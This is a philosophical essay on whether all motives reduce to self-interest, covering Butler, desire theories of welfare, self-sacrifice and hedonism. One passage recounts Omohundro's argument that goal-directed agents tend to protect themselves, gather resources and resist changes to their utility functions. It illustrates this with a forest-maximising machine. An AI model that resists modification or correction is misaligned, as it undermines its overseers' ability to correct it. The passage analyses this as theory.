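# Many desires and one utility function: whether an agent's motives reduce to a single self-regarding objective

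## What is the difference between wanting a thing and wanting one's own welfare?

People want many things, such as a meal, a friend's recovery, a rival's defeat or an hour of quiet. They also want their own lives to go well. Psychological egoism is the theory that people want only their own welfare for its own sake, and want everything else because they expect to be better off for having it. Philosophers have argued about the theory for centuries, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the late twentieth century. Economists and computer scientists often describe an agent (anything that chooses between actions, whether a person, an animal or a program) as maximising a single "utility function". Having a single objective does not make an agent self-interested, because that objective may have nothing to do with the agent's own good.

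Suppose a man buys petrol and burns down the warehouse of a business partner who cheated him, knowing that the police will catch him and that he will lose his savings and some years of his life. He wants the petrol to burn the warehouse, and he wants to burn the warehouse to hurt the partner. If asked why he wants to hurt the partner, he may have no further reason to give. His desire for petrol is instrumental, meaning that he wants it only as a means to something else. His desire to hurt the partner looks like a terminal desire, a desire for something for its own sake. (Many philosophers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, say "ultimate" or "intrinsic" instead.) Another man ruins himself just as thoroughly by hiding a friend from a violent regime, and his reasons seem to end at the friend's safety. An egoist must hold that each man has a further reason,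 which is some benefit he expects for himself.

### Butler's two kinds of desire

Both men are variations on a case from Joseph Butler (1692–1752), an Anglican clergyman who published fifteen of his sermons in 1726. He was arguing against the "selfish" theories associated with Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*. In the eleventh sermon, *Upon the Love of Our Neighbor*, Butler contrasts an act of revenge or friendship by which a man "runs upon certain ruin" with one done from "cool consideration that it will be to my own advantage". He thought the two motives were so different that they needed different names.

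Butler called the cool motive self-love. On his account, everyone has a general desire for their own happiness. The object of this desire is "somewhat internal", namely the person's own enjoyment or satisfaction, whether or not they have a clear idea of what that would consist in. Self-love leads people to pursue external things only as means. Butler distinguished it from particular affections, passions and appetites, which are each directed at some particular thing and "rest in the external things themselves". In the vocabulary above, self-love is one terminal desire served by many instrumental desires, while each particular passion is a separate terminal desire. A convenient modern term for the passions is "external desires", since their object is something other than the agent's own welfare.

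Wanting a thing and wanting one's own welfare can lead to the same action, such as eating dinner. In a note to his first sermon, *Upon the Social Nature of Man*, Butler separates the two motives with a pair of imagined cases, each of which leaves one out. In the first, a man rushes into certain ruin to gratify a present desire, which nobody would call self-love. In the second, a man does a long and laborious job for the promise of a great reward, without being told what the reward will be. No particular passion can explain his labour, since he has no particular thing to desire, so he must be working for his own good in general.

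The pair shows that the two motives are different in kind, but not how often people act on either, and Butler did not claim that it did. The motives mix. Someone eating lunch, for example, may be hungry and may also think that skipping meals is bad for them. In the preface to the sermons, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in *Five Sermons* (2010), Butler grants that people often cannot tell how much each motive contributes, even to their own actions.

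Hunger keeps the body alive, but its object, Butler says, is "merely food". He thought a man who hated himself would feel the pain of hunger as much as he would feel gout. Conversely, he thought there could be creatures with any amount of self-love who cared nothing for other people's esteem, except where their happiness depended on it. Hunger has the function of preserving the individual, much as a kidney has a function, but the hungry person need not have that function in mind.

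Butler separates the desire for one's own welfare from desires for particular things, which include selfish and kind desires alike. He counts hunger, ambition, revenge, curiosity and love of one's neighbour among the latter, and calls ambition, revenge and benevolence "equally interested or disinterested". Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, says that people have sacrificed themselves out of malice, to injure others, about as often as they have to save them. Some desires for external things concern nobody's good or harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral, and who might arrange in his will for it to happen after his death.

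One also cannot tell from people's behaviour which kind of desire they have. Two misers could save and spend identically for different reasons. If one wants riches for their own sake, with no thought of using them, then on Butler's account his passion has as little to do with self-love as benevolence has. If the other wants them for the security and satisfaction they will bring him, he is acting from self-love.

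Butler even regretted that people had so little self-love. In the preface to *Five Sermons*, he complains that they sacrifice their greatest known interest to a whim or a hatred every day, and says that a steadier regard for their own good in this life would prevent countless follies and vices. The complaint makes sense, even from a preacher, because by self-love he means a desire for one's good overall.

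Wanting one's long-term good on the whole requires a concept of it, and children acquire that concept late, as Adams (1998) points out in *Self-Love and the Vices of Self-Preference*. He had the idea of "my teddy bear" well before he had the idea of "my life", and he could already be selfish about the bear. A small child's selfishness therefore cannot be an excess of self-love. Adams also separates a desire that involves oneself from a desire for one's own good. Wanting to be a good parent is self-regarding, in his terms, because the parent has to be oneself, but the aim is to do right by the child. Self-hatred is also self-regarding, and it aims at nothing good for the person who has it. These all count as external desires by the definition given above. That stretches the word a little, since they are external to the agent's welfare but may still be about the agent.

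A person can also benefit from satisfying a desire that is not for his own welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sees somebody with his hair on fire and wants to help him, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. He will benefit if he succeeds, but his desire is still for another person's good, because he thinks of the person he wants to help as someone else.

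### Egoism, and what welfare is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines psychological egoism as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. The claim describes how people are and leaves open how they ought to be. An egoist can agree that people help each other as a means to their own welfare, and that they misjudge their interests or are too weak-willed to pursue them. The theory excludes any terminal desire for something else. Because it covers every desire of every person, a single exception refutes it, even one that isn't noble. The madman's tea party would be enough, although, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it would leave open whether anybody has a terminal desire for another person's good.

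How much the claim says depends on what welfare is. Philosophers generally use the word for what is good for a person in itself rather than as a means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, and they mostly follow a threefold division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* of 1984:

- Hedonist theories identify a person's welfare with pleasure, or with having the happiest life.
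- Desire theories identify it with getting what one wants, which may happen without one's feeling anything or even knowing.
- Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them.

The arsonist comes out differently under each. A hedonist would weigh an evening's glee against years in a cell. Someone with an objective list would probably say that he had thrown away most of what was on it. A desire theorist who counts every desire has to allow that he may have done rather well, since the thing he most wanted has happened. On that view of welfare any deliberate act serves the agent's interest, and egoism becomes true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this would not content egoists, who mean to offer an empirical theory that observation could refute. The more plausible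 desire theories count only self-regarding desires, though philosophers disagree about which those are. (Butler had his own reply to people who call every desire self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, and a separate argument that pleasure itself depends on external desires.)

### Three things "it maximises one thing" can mean

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. Suppose a woman has the money to do one of three things: pay for a treatment that will cure her brother, clean up a polluted stream, or finance the defeat of a politician she detests. She prefers them in that order, so we can assign them 10, 7 and 2. When an option's outcome is uncertain, its number is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. A gamble with an even chance of the cure or the politician's defeat gets 6,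 so if these numbers also represent her preferences under risk, she would rather have the stream cleaned up for certain than take the gamble.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines a utility-maximising agent as one that chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of future utility values, with later values discounted. Nothing in this definition requires utility to mean usefulness or pleasure, and the values can be assigned to anything. According to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an artificial agent's goals may concern whatever it is aware of, "from its own inputs and outputs to distant physical objects". A designer who knows what sorts of object the agent will encounter can define its utility by the states of those objects, as in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

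Reward is the number that a learning system receives during training and that the training algorithm is designed to increase. A program learning a board game, for example, might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The people who build the system usually care about some change in the world, and *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* calls any reward signal "only a proxy" for that. A utility function represents what an agent prefers, while a reward is an event in its history. Whether a trained system comes to want its reward is an empirical question. Neither utility nor reward is, by definition, a measure of how well things are going for the agent.

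Someone who says that an agent "maximises one thing" may be making any of three claims. The ranking claim is that the agent's choices fit a single consistent ordering of outcomes, so that some utility function describes them. The single-aim claim is that the agent has only one terminal desire, for as much as possible of one quantity. The own-welfare claim is that this quantity is the agent's own welfare. Egoism combines the single-aim and own-welfare claims. It doesn't need the ranking claim, since a weak-willed egoist may prefer sobriety at noon and whisky at midnight while caring only about himself.

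Suppose a machine's only goal is to make the forest on a certain island as large as possible. If it is competent, its choices will fit one ranking. It will also look after itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recounts Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their utility functions, because doing so helps them reach the goal. The machine wants to survive only because its survival helps the forest grow, though an observer who watched it fight off thieves might well take it for an egoist. If its parts could be made into an irrigation pump that grew more trees than the machine could plant, it would let itself be dismantled.

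It is unclear whether such a machine has any welfare to pursue. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) summarizes the dispute over agents built on language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some of these agents may have welfare without being conscious, Fanciullo denies that the leading theories of welfare extend to current agents, and Veit holds that only sentient beings have welfare. Suppose the most generous view is right, and the machine is better off whenever it gets what it wants. Its welfare would then improve as the forest did, but what it wanted would still be the forest.

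A vain man is the opposite case. He wants to be comfortable, to win every argument he is in, and to be famous after he is dead. Each of these desires is about himself and none is a means to the others, so he has three aims. He never considers his overall good, and he drinks more than he should. The single-aim claim and the own-welfare claim are therefore both false of him, even though his desires are all about himself. The ranking claim may also fail if he gives up comfort to win an argument on Monday and does the reverse on Tuesday with nothing to explain the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines egoism as the claim that all of a person's ultimate desires are egoistic. That definition would allow several separate desires, each for a different benefit to oneself, while a version requiring one ultimate aim would not.

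The woman with the brother, the stream and the politician has three terminal desires, all external. If her preferences are consistent, the ranking claim is true of her, and one utility function describes everything she does. For such a function to exist, her choices need only be consistent with one another, and she may care about anything. The function does not add a fourth desire. She wants her brother cured, and the 10 beside his name represents how much she wants it compared with the rest, so changing it to 20 would not benefit either of them.

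## Is every action self-interested because it serves the agent's own desire?

Some people believe psychological egoism without feeling any need for evidence, because they think it follows from what it is to act. The man who hid his friend from the regime wanted to hide him. He did what he wanted, so he was pleasing himself, and whatever it cost him he was acting in his own interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this argument under the name "desire ownership". In steps, it runs as follows:

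1. Whenever someone acts voluntarily, she acts on a desire of her own.
2. If the act succeeds, it satisfies that desire.
3. Whatever satisfies her desire satisfies her.
4. So in every voluntary act she is seeking her own satisfaction.
5. To seek one's own satisfaction is to act from self-interest.
6. So every voluntary act is self-interested.

### Whose desire it is, and what it is for

Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition, but step 3 uses "satisfies" in a different sense. An event satisfies a desire by being what the desire was for, whether or not anyone finds out, while it satisfies a person by pleasing him. In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) points out that either can happen without the other. People win fame or power and find it empty, and they work for things they do not expect to live to see. If a madman provides in his will for a chimpanzees' tea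 party and the party is held, his desire is satisfied, but he is dead and gets no pleasure from it.

Even if success always pleased people, step 4 would not follow, because an act can have a result that was not its aim. LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, imagines a woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy. She will probably enjoy his pleasure, and it would be a strange marriage if she expected to be miserable. Another woman might cook the same meal purely for the enjoyment she will get out of his gratitude. LaFollette thinks they would behave differently if each could get the same satisfaction some easier way. The second woman would gladly skip the cooking, and the first would not. (Some egoists hold that pleasure is what everyone is really after, but they need a further argument for that.)

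According to Moran, the argument confuses the subject of a desire, the person who has it, with its object, the thing desired. Egoism is a claim about objects, since it restricts what people can want for its own sake, but steps 1 to 3 establish only a fact about subjects. Similarly, every letter has a sender, but it doesn't follow that people write only to themselves. A man who helps a stranger across the street gets what he wants, which is for the stranger to get across safely. An egoist who calls this self-interest because the desire is the man's own is assuming the conclusion.

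Feinberg argues that although every voluntary action comes from the agent's own motive, it does not follow that every voluntary action comes from a selfish motive. The first claim is a tautology, and a tautology cannot entail a factual claim like the second. He adds that if having a motive were enough to make an act selfish, a person could act unselfishly only by acting without a motive.

Moran also finds the egoist's restriction arbitrary. People seem to want fame, revenge, twelve-tone music and raw shellfish for their own sakes, so why should another person's good be the one thing nobody can want that way? This is a problem for someone who believes in pure revenge but doubts pure kindness. A consistent egoist will say that revenge and shellfish are also means to the agent's own welfare, but he will need evidence for this, because the ownership argument provides none.

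Butler states this argument in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* in order to reject it. He grants that love of one's neighbour is as much a man's own affection as self-love is. If that makes it self-love, he says, then no creature can act from anything else. He objects that "this is not the language of mankind." If people did talk this way, he adds, they would need new words to distinguish acting from cool self-interest from acting out of friendship or hatred to one's own ruin.

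If we call every voluntary act selfish, as the egoist does, we will still want to distinguish a friend who lends us money because we are in trouble from one who lends it to have a hold over us. We might call the first "selfish towards others" and the second "selfish towards himself". Whether anyone is ever selfish towards others would then be as open a question as it was before we changed the vocabulary. Butler accepted that "everyone is at liberty to use words as he pleases". His reply removes an argument for egoism but doesn't show that egoism is false, for which he had a separate argument about happiness.

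### Two soldiers and a grenade

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the men around him with one who pushes someone else onto a grenade to save himself. It uses the comparison to show the problem with defining "selfish" as only "doing what one most wants". Under that definition, the two soldiers are equally selfish, because each did what he most wanted. The word can then no longer convey the difference between them, which would matter to anyone deciding which of them to serve alongside.

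No observation could count against egoism in this sense, because it predicts nothing. If the first soldier had run away, running away would have been what he most wanted. Someone who knows only that a soldier will do what he most wants cannot tell whether he will fall on the grenade, run, or push. Similarly, one can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour. Egoism doesn't explain much after the fact either. LaFollette remarks that Gandhi and Idi Amin both acted according to their interests, and that the egoist cannot explain why each had the interests he had.

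An egoist can offer an empirical hypothesis about the first soldier. Perhaps he foresaw years of guilt if he let the others die, and thought a quick death would be better for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it true of all of them. It adds that a man who would feel such guilt may already have a desire to do what is right, which is not a desire for his own welfare. Feinberg also takes seriously the cynic who thinks that people always deceive themselves about their motives. He finds no fallacy in the cynic's view, because people often do deceive themselves. But showing that they always do would take a great deal of evidence, and Feinberg, writing in 1978, thought that nobody had it.

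LaFollette suspects that egoism owes its appeal to this ambiguity, because its defenders switch to another version whenever someone refutes the one they started with. That seems right. People find it obvious that we act on our own desires, and they can easily feel that this truism proves the disillusioning factual claim that nobody ever wants anything but their own good.

### Is self-sacrifice possible if welfare is getting what one wants?

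The ownership argument is harder to dismiss when its defender supports step 5 with a desire theory of welfare. Philosophers have reasons unrelated to egoism for holding such a theory. One is that a person's good ought to be something she could care about, which a theory based on her own desires seems to guarantee. But if every desire counts, the soldier on the grenade, who got what he most wanted, apparently did the best thing for himself. The economist Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that this was "definitional egoism".

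It still isn't egoism about motives. A desire theory of welfare concerns what makes a life go well, and psychological egoism concerns what people aim at. If the desire theory is true, saving the others was good for the soldier because he wanted it, and what he wanted was that they should live. The philosopher Thomas Schwartz argued that the desire theory amounts to egoism, since it implies that nobody ever prefers anything but his own good. Perhaps it does imply that, but it does not follow that people prefer things *because* those things are good for them. (The machine in the earlier example, which wanted only a larger forest, was in the same position.)

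The desire theory does threaten the idea of self-sacrifice. In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) considered theories that identify a person's self-interest with what he most wants to do, all things considered, when fully informed. He argued that self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed, and contrary to the agent's self-interest. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do, and if it is also informed, these theories imply that it is in his self-interest. No act can therefore meet all three conditions, so these theories make self-sacrifice logically impossible.

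Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He is not rich but has a large life insurance policy. After thinking it over, he takes his own life in a way that looks like an accident. The sons go to college and live happily. It seems obvious that the father sacrificed himself, yet on the theories Overvold criticises, he did what was best for himself. Saying that he acted from duty rather than desire doesn't avoid this conclusion, because Overvold uses "want" for any motive, including a sense of duty.

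Richard Brandt, one of the philosophers Overvold criticized, had defended a theory of this kind in 1972 but came to agree with the criticism. In 1982 he wrote that self-interest and self-sacrifice can differ only if satisfying some of one's desires is not in one's interest. By the time of *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) he rejected the desire theory altogether, partly because we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens, and partly because the theory works badly for desires that change. He also thought that self-sacrifice requires the agent to believe he is acting for somebody else's benefit. This seems a useful addition because it rules out the arsonist who burned his partner's warehouse. He acted voluntarily, knew what he would lose, and could have done better for himself by staying at home, but few people would call him self-sacrificing.

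#### Counting only some desires

An obvious repair is to count only self-regarding desires towards welfare. The father's desire for his sons' education would then not count, and dying for it would be a loss to him. But it is hard to say which desires are self-regarding. Overvold proposed to count a desire only if its object logically requires the agent to exist when the desire is satisfied. This test counts the desire to eat a good meal, since the agent must exist to eat it, but excludes the father's desire that his sons attend college, since they can attend whether or not he exists.

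This test counts some desires that look altruistic as self-regarding. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, discusses the desire that *I* help you learn to ride a bike. I have to exist to help you, so the desire passes. But if I buy you the bike at considerable cost to myself, it seems wrong to say that I benefit as much as I would from satisfying any other equally strong self-regarding desire. Brandt noticed a similar problem with the desire to act morally. If one of a person's main interests is to do right himself, then on Overvold's account doing right might never be against his interest. A soldier who falls on the grenade because he wants above all to do his duty would again count as acting in his own interest.

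The test also excludes desires that seem to matter to a person's welfare. The vain man of the previous section wants to be famous after his death. That desire is plainly about him, but it fails the test because he could be famous without being alive at the time. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, objects that if a fan's heart's desire was for his team to win, and it won, his evening has surely gone well in at least one respect. On Overvold's account, the victory does not in itself benefit him, because the team could have won without him.

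#### Counting every desire over a whole life

Heathwood defends a desire theory that counts every desire. He thinks the problem arises because Overvold's opponents compare two lives by asking which one the agent prefers at the moment of choice. Heathwood would instead add up the satisfied and frustrated desires in each life from beginning to end, giving more weight to stronger desires but no extra weight to present ones.

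To illustrate the father's case with invented numbers, suppose that satisfying his desire for his sons' education is worth 50, that the frustrations of his last hours subtract 5, and that his other desires would bring him a net 3 in each later year of life. If he dies, the total is 45. If he lives for another forty years without sending his sons to college, the frustrated desire might subtract 50 while the rest of his life adds 120, for a total of 70. Living is better for him, and he knows it, but he prefers to die because he now cares more about his sons than about the desires he would have later. His death can therefore be a self-sacrifice. Heathwood's theory also distinguishes the soldier who falls on the grenade from the one who pushes, because only the first loses the satisfactions he would have had later.

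Heathwood uses an example to answer the objection that nobody would choose the life with less total desire satisfaction if they vividly understood both totals. In the example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she will live in decadence, which she will want and enjoy, while everyone else is miserable and she does not mind. In the second, she will toil and hate it, while everyone else flourishes and she does not care that they do. She can see that the first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because of what she cares about now.

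Small sacrifices are harder for the theory to explain, because the agent doesn't lose her future by making them. Heathwood imagines Alice, who badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen instead. Since she chose the soup kitchen, she seems to have wanted that more, and so to have got more of what she wanted. Heathwood replies that we should judge the evening at the disco by the desires she would have had there, for the song that was playing and the person she was dancing with. Satisfying these might well have outweighed everything she got from the soup kitchen. If we stipulate that she would have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, the theory does imply that she made no sacrifice, but it is then no longer clear that she made one.

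Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person desires whatever she is disposed to try to bring about. In the other sense, she desires only what genuinely attracts her. Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but let your friend have it because that seems the selfless thing to do, and you never regret it. In the behavioural sense you wanted your friend to have the slice, but you were attracted to eating it yourself. Heathwood now thinks that only genuine attractions count towards welfare, so on his view you were worse off for giving the slice away.

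If he is right, the ownership argument changes the meaning of "desire" as well as "satisfies". People always act on their desires in the behavioural sense, but satisfying such a desire need not benefit them. Satisfying a genuine attraction does benefit them, but people often act without one.

Mariqueo-Russell doubts that the distinction is enough. A parent who gives up her life to save her children may be enthusiastic about doing it, and we would still call it a sacrifice. He also thinks that Heathwood's earlier appeal to future desires misdescribes some cases, such as spending a dull day handing out leaflets about air pollution instead of lying in the park, which feels like acting against one's stronger desires at the time. He suggests that desires don't always motivate in proportion to their strength, so a person can act on a weaker desire to help. The father is a much easier case for the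 desire theory than the leafleter, and philosophers have not settled how to treat small, everyday sacrifices.

Sacrifice is a poor test of an unselfish motive, though. Heathwood accepts that giving to charity was no sacrifice if guilt would have left the giver worse off had she refused. She might still have given for the sake of the people who needed the money, and not for her own benefit. The arsonist's act, by contrast, can ruin him even though he didn't do it for anyone's good.

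### What an egoist can still say

An egoist might concede that the soldier wanted to save the others but insist that the desire had selfish origins. On this view, infants want things only for themselves. They learn that kindness and duty bring praise and comfort, and eventually want to be kind or dutiful for its own sake. Feinberg reports that egoists often appeal to moral education, since parents teach good behaviour with rewards and punishments.

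The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this story, even if true, is incompatible with egoism, because people end up with terminal desires for things other than their own welfare. Suppose a girl practises the piano because her mother gives her sweets, and at thirty she plays alone in the evenings because she loves the music. The sweets help to explain why she loves it, but she isn't playing for sweets. For Feinberg, whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, not its origin. For the origin to matter, the egoist would have to show that such desires soon fade once they stop serving the agent's welfare, and according to the Encyclopedia, evidence for that has not emerged.

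LaFollette defends a similar thesis, that a person will keep up an activity only if it satisfies what she sees as her self-interest. She need not aim at this, and the activity need not serve her better than the alternatives would. His example is a meat-eater who decides on moral grounds to become a vegetarian and at first has to force herself. If the new diet becomes a satisfying habit, she will keep to it. If it never does, she will either lapse and feel guilty or persuade herself that the moral arguments were bad.

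The thesis is plausible about diets, and LaFollette sensibly concludes that moral teachers should help people enjoy acting well instead of merely imploring them to do it. He supports the thesis with the principle that people repeat what rewards them, but he does not test it. The thesis also counts almost any satisfaction, including that of having done right, so it would be hard to find an activity that people keep up without any. And because it is about what people keep doing, it does not apply to the soldier's single act of falling on a grenade.

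Gregory Kavka proposed a different, weaker form of egoism, which he called predominant egoism. Seven Pillars Institute's *Predominant Egoism* divides it into two claims. The first is that until people reach a desirable level of security and welfare, their self-interested concerns tend to override their altruistic and idealistic ones. The second is that people seldom act significantly against their own interests, except for family, close friends, or causes they feel strongly connected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on Kavka's view, when people act unselfishly for people or causes they are not attached to, they typically sacrifice little and help others a lot.

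The grenade case doesn't refute Kavka's claim, because he allows exceptions. The claim still isn't trivial, since we could discover that hungry and frightened people regularly give up a great deal for strangers. But he has abandoned the claim that people cannot want another's good for its own sake, which was the egoist's ground for saying that nobody can be moved to make a sacrifice without compensation. He is left with an estimate of how often self-interest outweighs other motives. Butler would probably have thought the estimate too high, since he complained that people have too little self-love. The father who died for his sons fits Kavka's exceptions, but the arsonist does not, because he ruined himself for nobody's benefit.

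## Could the desire for one's own happiness be the only ultimate desire?

An egoist who gives up the argument from ownership can still make the psychological claim that people want only their own happiness for its own sake. By happiness he usually means pleasure. Nilsson (2013), in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson as saying that egoism's defenders "inevitably invoke" the desire for pleasure to save their theory.

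*Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) distinguishes two forms of this view, intrinsic and reductive hedonism. Suppose a woman wants a new watch. According to intrinsic hedonism, she does want the watch, but only because she expects it to please her, and pleasure is the only thing she wants for its own sake. According to reductive hedonism, she doesn't, strictly speaking, want the watch, and what she calls a desire for it is a desire for the pleasure she connects with owning it.

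### Butler's stone

People enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone. Butler's explanation, in the eleventh sermon, is that we have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concludes that our appetites are for "external things themselves, distinct from the pleasure arising from them". Sober named the argument "Butler's stone", and Tilley reconstructs it with one premise and one conclusion:

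1. Some external things give us pleasure because we already wanted them and have now got them, and they could not have given us that pleasure otherwise.
2. So we sometimes desire external things themselves, and not the pleasure they bring.

An "external thing" here is anything except one's own pleasure, so it includes a night's sleep or a kind deed. The premise needs the word "some" because a cool breeze can please a person who had no prior desire for one. With that restriction, the premise is plausible. News of a football result delights one listener but not another, and the obvious difference is that the first wanted the team to win.

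Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. An intrinsic hedonist can agree that a man enjoys his dinner only because he wanted it, and add that he wanted it because he expected to enjoy it. The expectation comes before the desire, the dinner and the pleasure, and Butler's premise covers only those last three. To refute intrinsic hedonism, Butler would have to show that some desires for external things do not come from an expectation of pleasure, and this doesn't follow from the fact that the pleasure itself comes after the desire.

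Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, reads Butler's premise as the stronger claim that an object cannot satisfy us unless we want it for its own sake. This is somewhat plausible, since people seldom get much joy from things they want purely as means, such as the arsonist's petrol. If it is true, anyone who enjoys his dinner has a terminal desire for dinner, and intrinsic hedonism is false. But an intrinsic hedonist has no reason to grant the stronger premise, because he thinks that people enjoy their dinners even though nobody has a terminal desire for dinner.

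### Kames's repair

Henry Home, Lord Kames (1696–1782), a Scottish jurist and philosopher, published a version of the argument in 1751 that might seem to close the gap. He argued that a benevolent deed will gratify only a person who desires to do it, so the prospect of gratification must come from that desire. He concluded that the desire comes before the prospect, so the prospect cannot have produced it.

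Tilley replies that people can expect pleasure from something they do not yet want. Suppose a woman has never wanted to sing in a choir, but a friend whose judgement she trusts tells her that she would love it. She comes to expect that she would, which makes her want to join, and she enjoys the singing because she now wants to do it. Kames is right that she could not have enjoyed it without the desire, but she expected the pleasure before she had the desire.

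Tilley then tries to improve Kames's argument, but the new version also fails. In this version, the woman cannot have *strong* evidence that she will enjoy the choir until she wants to join it. It would be odd if none of our expectations of this kind rested on strong evidence when they first arose, so in some cases the desire must have come before the expectation. But the choir might resemble other activities that have pleased her every time, and differ from them only in ways that have never spoiled a pleasure for her. She would then have excellent grounds for expecting to enjoy it before she had any desire to join. Her present indifference is not evidence that she won't enjoy it, since the expectation is likely to produce the desire.

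Sober's objection therefore survives, although it shows only that desires *could* arise in the hedonist's order. Nilsson accepts that the stone does not refute intrinsic hedonism, but thinks it can be developed into a better argument. An employee might want her boss to be happy because happy bosses are easier to work for, and once she has that desire, she may also be pleased when he cheers up. A hedonist can easily explain her desire, but it is harder for him to explain why anyone comes to want the happiness of a person from whom they expect no such outside benefit. He could appeal to testimony again, since people tell one another that helping feels good, but he would still have to explain why it feels good to people who had no concern for others to begin with.

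### What the stone can do

Perhaps Butler was arguing against reductive hedonism instead. In his preface he complains of a "strange affectation in many people of explaining away all particular affections", by which he seems to mean people who think every desire is really a desire for pleasure. Nilsson believes the stone refutes this view.

Tilley disagrees, because a reductive hedonist will not understand the premise as Butler does. He will take "a desire for dinner" to mean a desire for the pleasure a man connects with dinner. He can accept the premise on that reading, but it no longer mentions any desire that leaves pleasure out, so the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion does follow on the ordinary reading, but the premise then assumes what he denies. Butler's argument might keep an undecided person from becoming a reductive hedonist, since most people will read the premise in the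 ordinary way, but it gives a convinced one no reason to change his mind. This limitation matters little, since Tilley remarks that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to find anyone who has clearly endorsed reductive hedonism in print.

Tilley thinks the stone is more useful as a way to block an inference he often meets in conversation. The inference is that because people normally get pleasure when they fulfil a desire for an external thing, they most likely desire only the external things they expect to enjoy, and desire only pleasure for its own sake. Its defenders offer intrinsic hedonism as part of the best explanation for the correlation between getting what we want and being pleased, not as a deductive conclusion. If we wanted only what we expected to enjoy, and were good at predicting what we would enjoy, we would usually be pleased when we got it.

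Butler's premise explains the correlation differently, since getting a thing often pleases us *because* we wanted it. This holds whatever made us want it. The result pleased the football supporter because he wanted his team to win. Whatever first led him to want that also helped cause his pleasure, but Tilley points out that the Big Bang did too, and neither explains why the result pleased him. We should therefore expect the correlation even if many of our desires have nothing to do with expected pleasure, so it is poor evidence of a connection.

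Tilley claims only that anyone who accepts the premise must give up the inference, and does not defend the premise itself. This conclusion is much weaker than what philosophers once claimed for Butler, but it still matters because the inference is probably what persuades most people who find hedonism obvious.

### An agent with self-love and nothing else

Another of Butler's arguments would refute intrinsic hedonism if its premises were true. He holds that happiness "consists in the gratification of particular passions", so we need such passions to be happy. Wanting to be happy does not make a person happy, any more than wanting riches makes him rich. A person whose self-love left "no room for any other principle" could not enjoy anything. Since people do enjoy things, they must have desires other than self-love.

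A small model shows how this is supposed to work. Let a man have desires d₁ to dₙ, with strengths w₁ to wₙ, and let sᵢ be 1 if he gets what dᵢ is for and 0 if he does not. His welfare is the weighted sum

W = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

(Skow, in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, states a version that also subtracts the value of frustrated desires, which makes no difference to the argument.)

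Suppose the man wants his dinner, with strength 3, and wants to finish the boat he is building, with strength 5. He also has a desire for his own welfare (self-love), d₀, with strength 2. For simplicity, let d₀ be the desire that W be greater than zero. If he gets his dinner and finishes the boat, these contribute 8, which satisfies d₀ as well, so W is 10. If he gets his dinner but the boat burns, W is 3 + 2 = 5. In both cases, self-love adds to the happiness he gets from satisfying his other desires. Butler allows for this, since he mentions the pleasure a person would take in knowing that he will be happy later.

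Without the desires for dinner and the boat, W = 2s₀. If the man gets what he wants, s₀ is 1 and W is 2, which is greater than zero, so he does get what he wants. If he does not, s₀ is 0 and W is 0, so he goes without. Both answers are consistent, and nothing in the world settles which is right, because W no longer depends on events such as a feast or a shipwreck. (The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same peculiarity.) The man also can't do anything to improve his position, since self-love would have, as Butler puts it, "absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about".

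*Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz, 2018) describes the difficulty as a circle in explanation. If pleasure requires a satisfied desire, and the man's only desire is for pleasure, then he can get pleasure only because his desire is satisfied, and his desire can be satisfied only because he is getting pleasure. Selfishness is not the cause, since the same circle arises when Dietz imagines two people madly in love, each of whom wants only the other's pleasure. Neither has anything to be pleased about until the other is pleased. *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz, 2021) generalises the point to any agent whose only desire is that its desires be satisfied.

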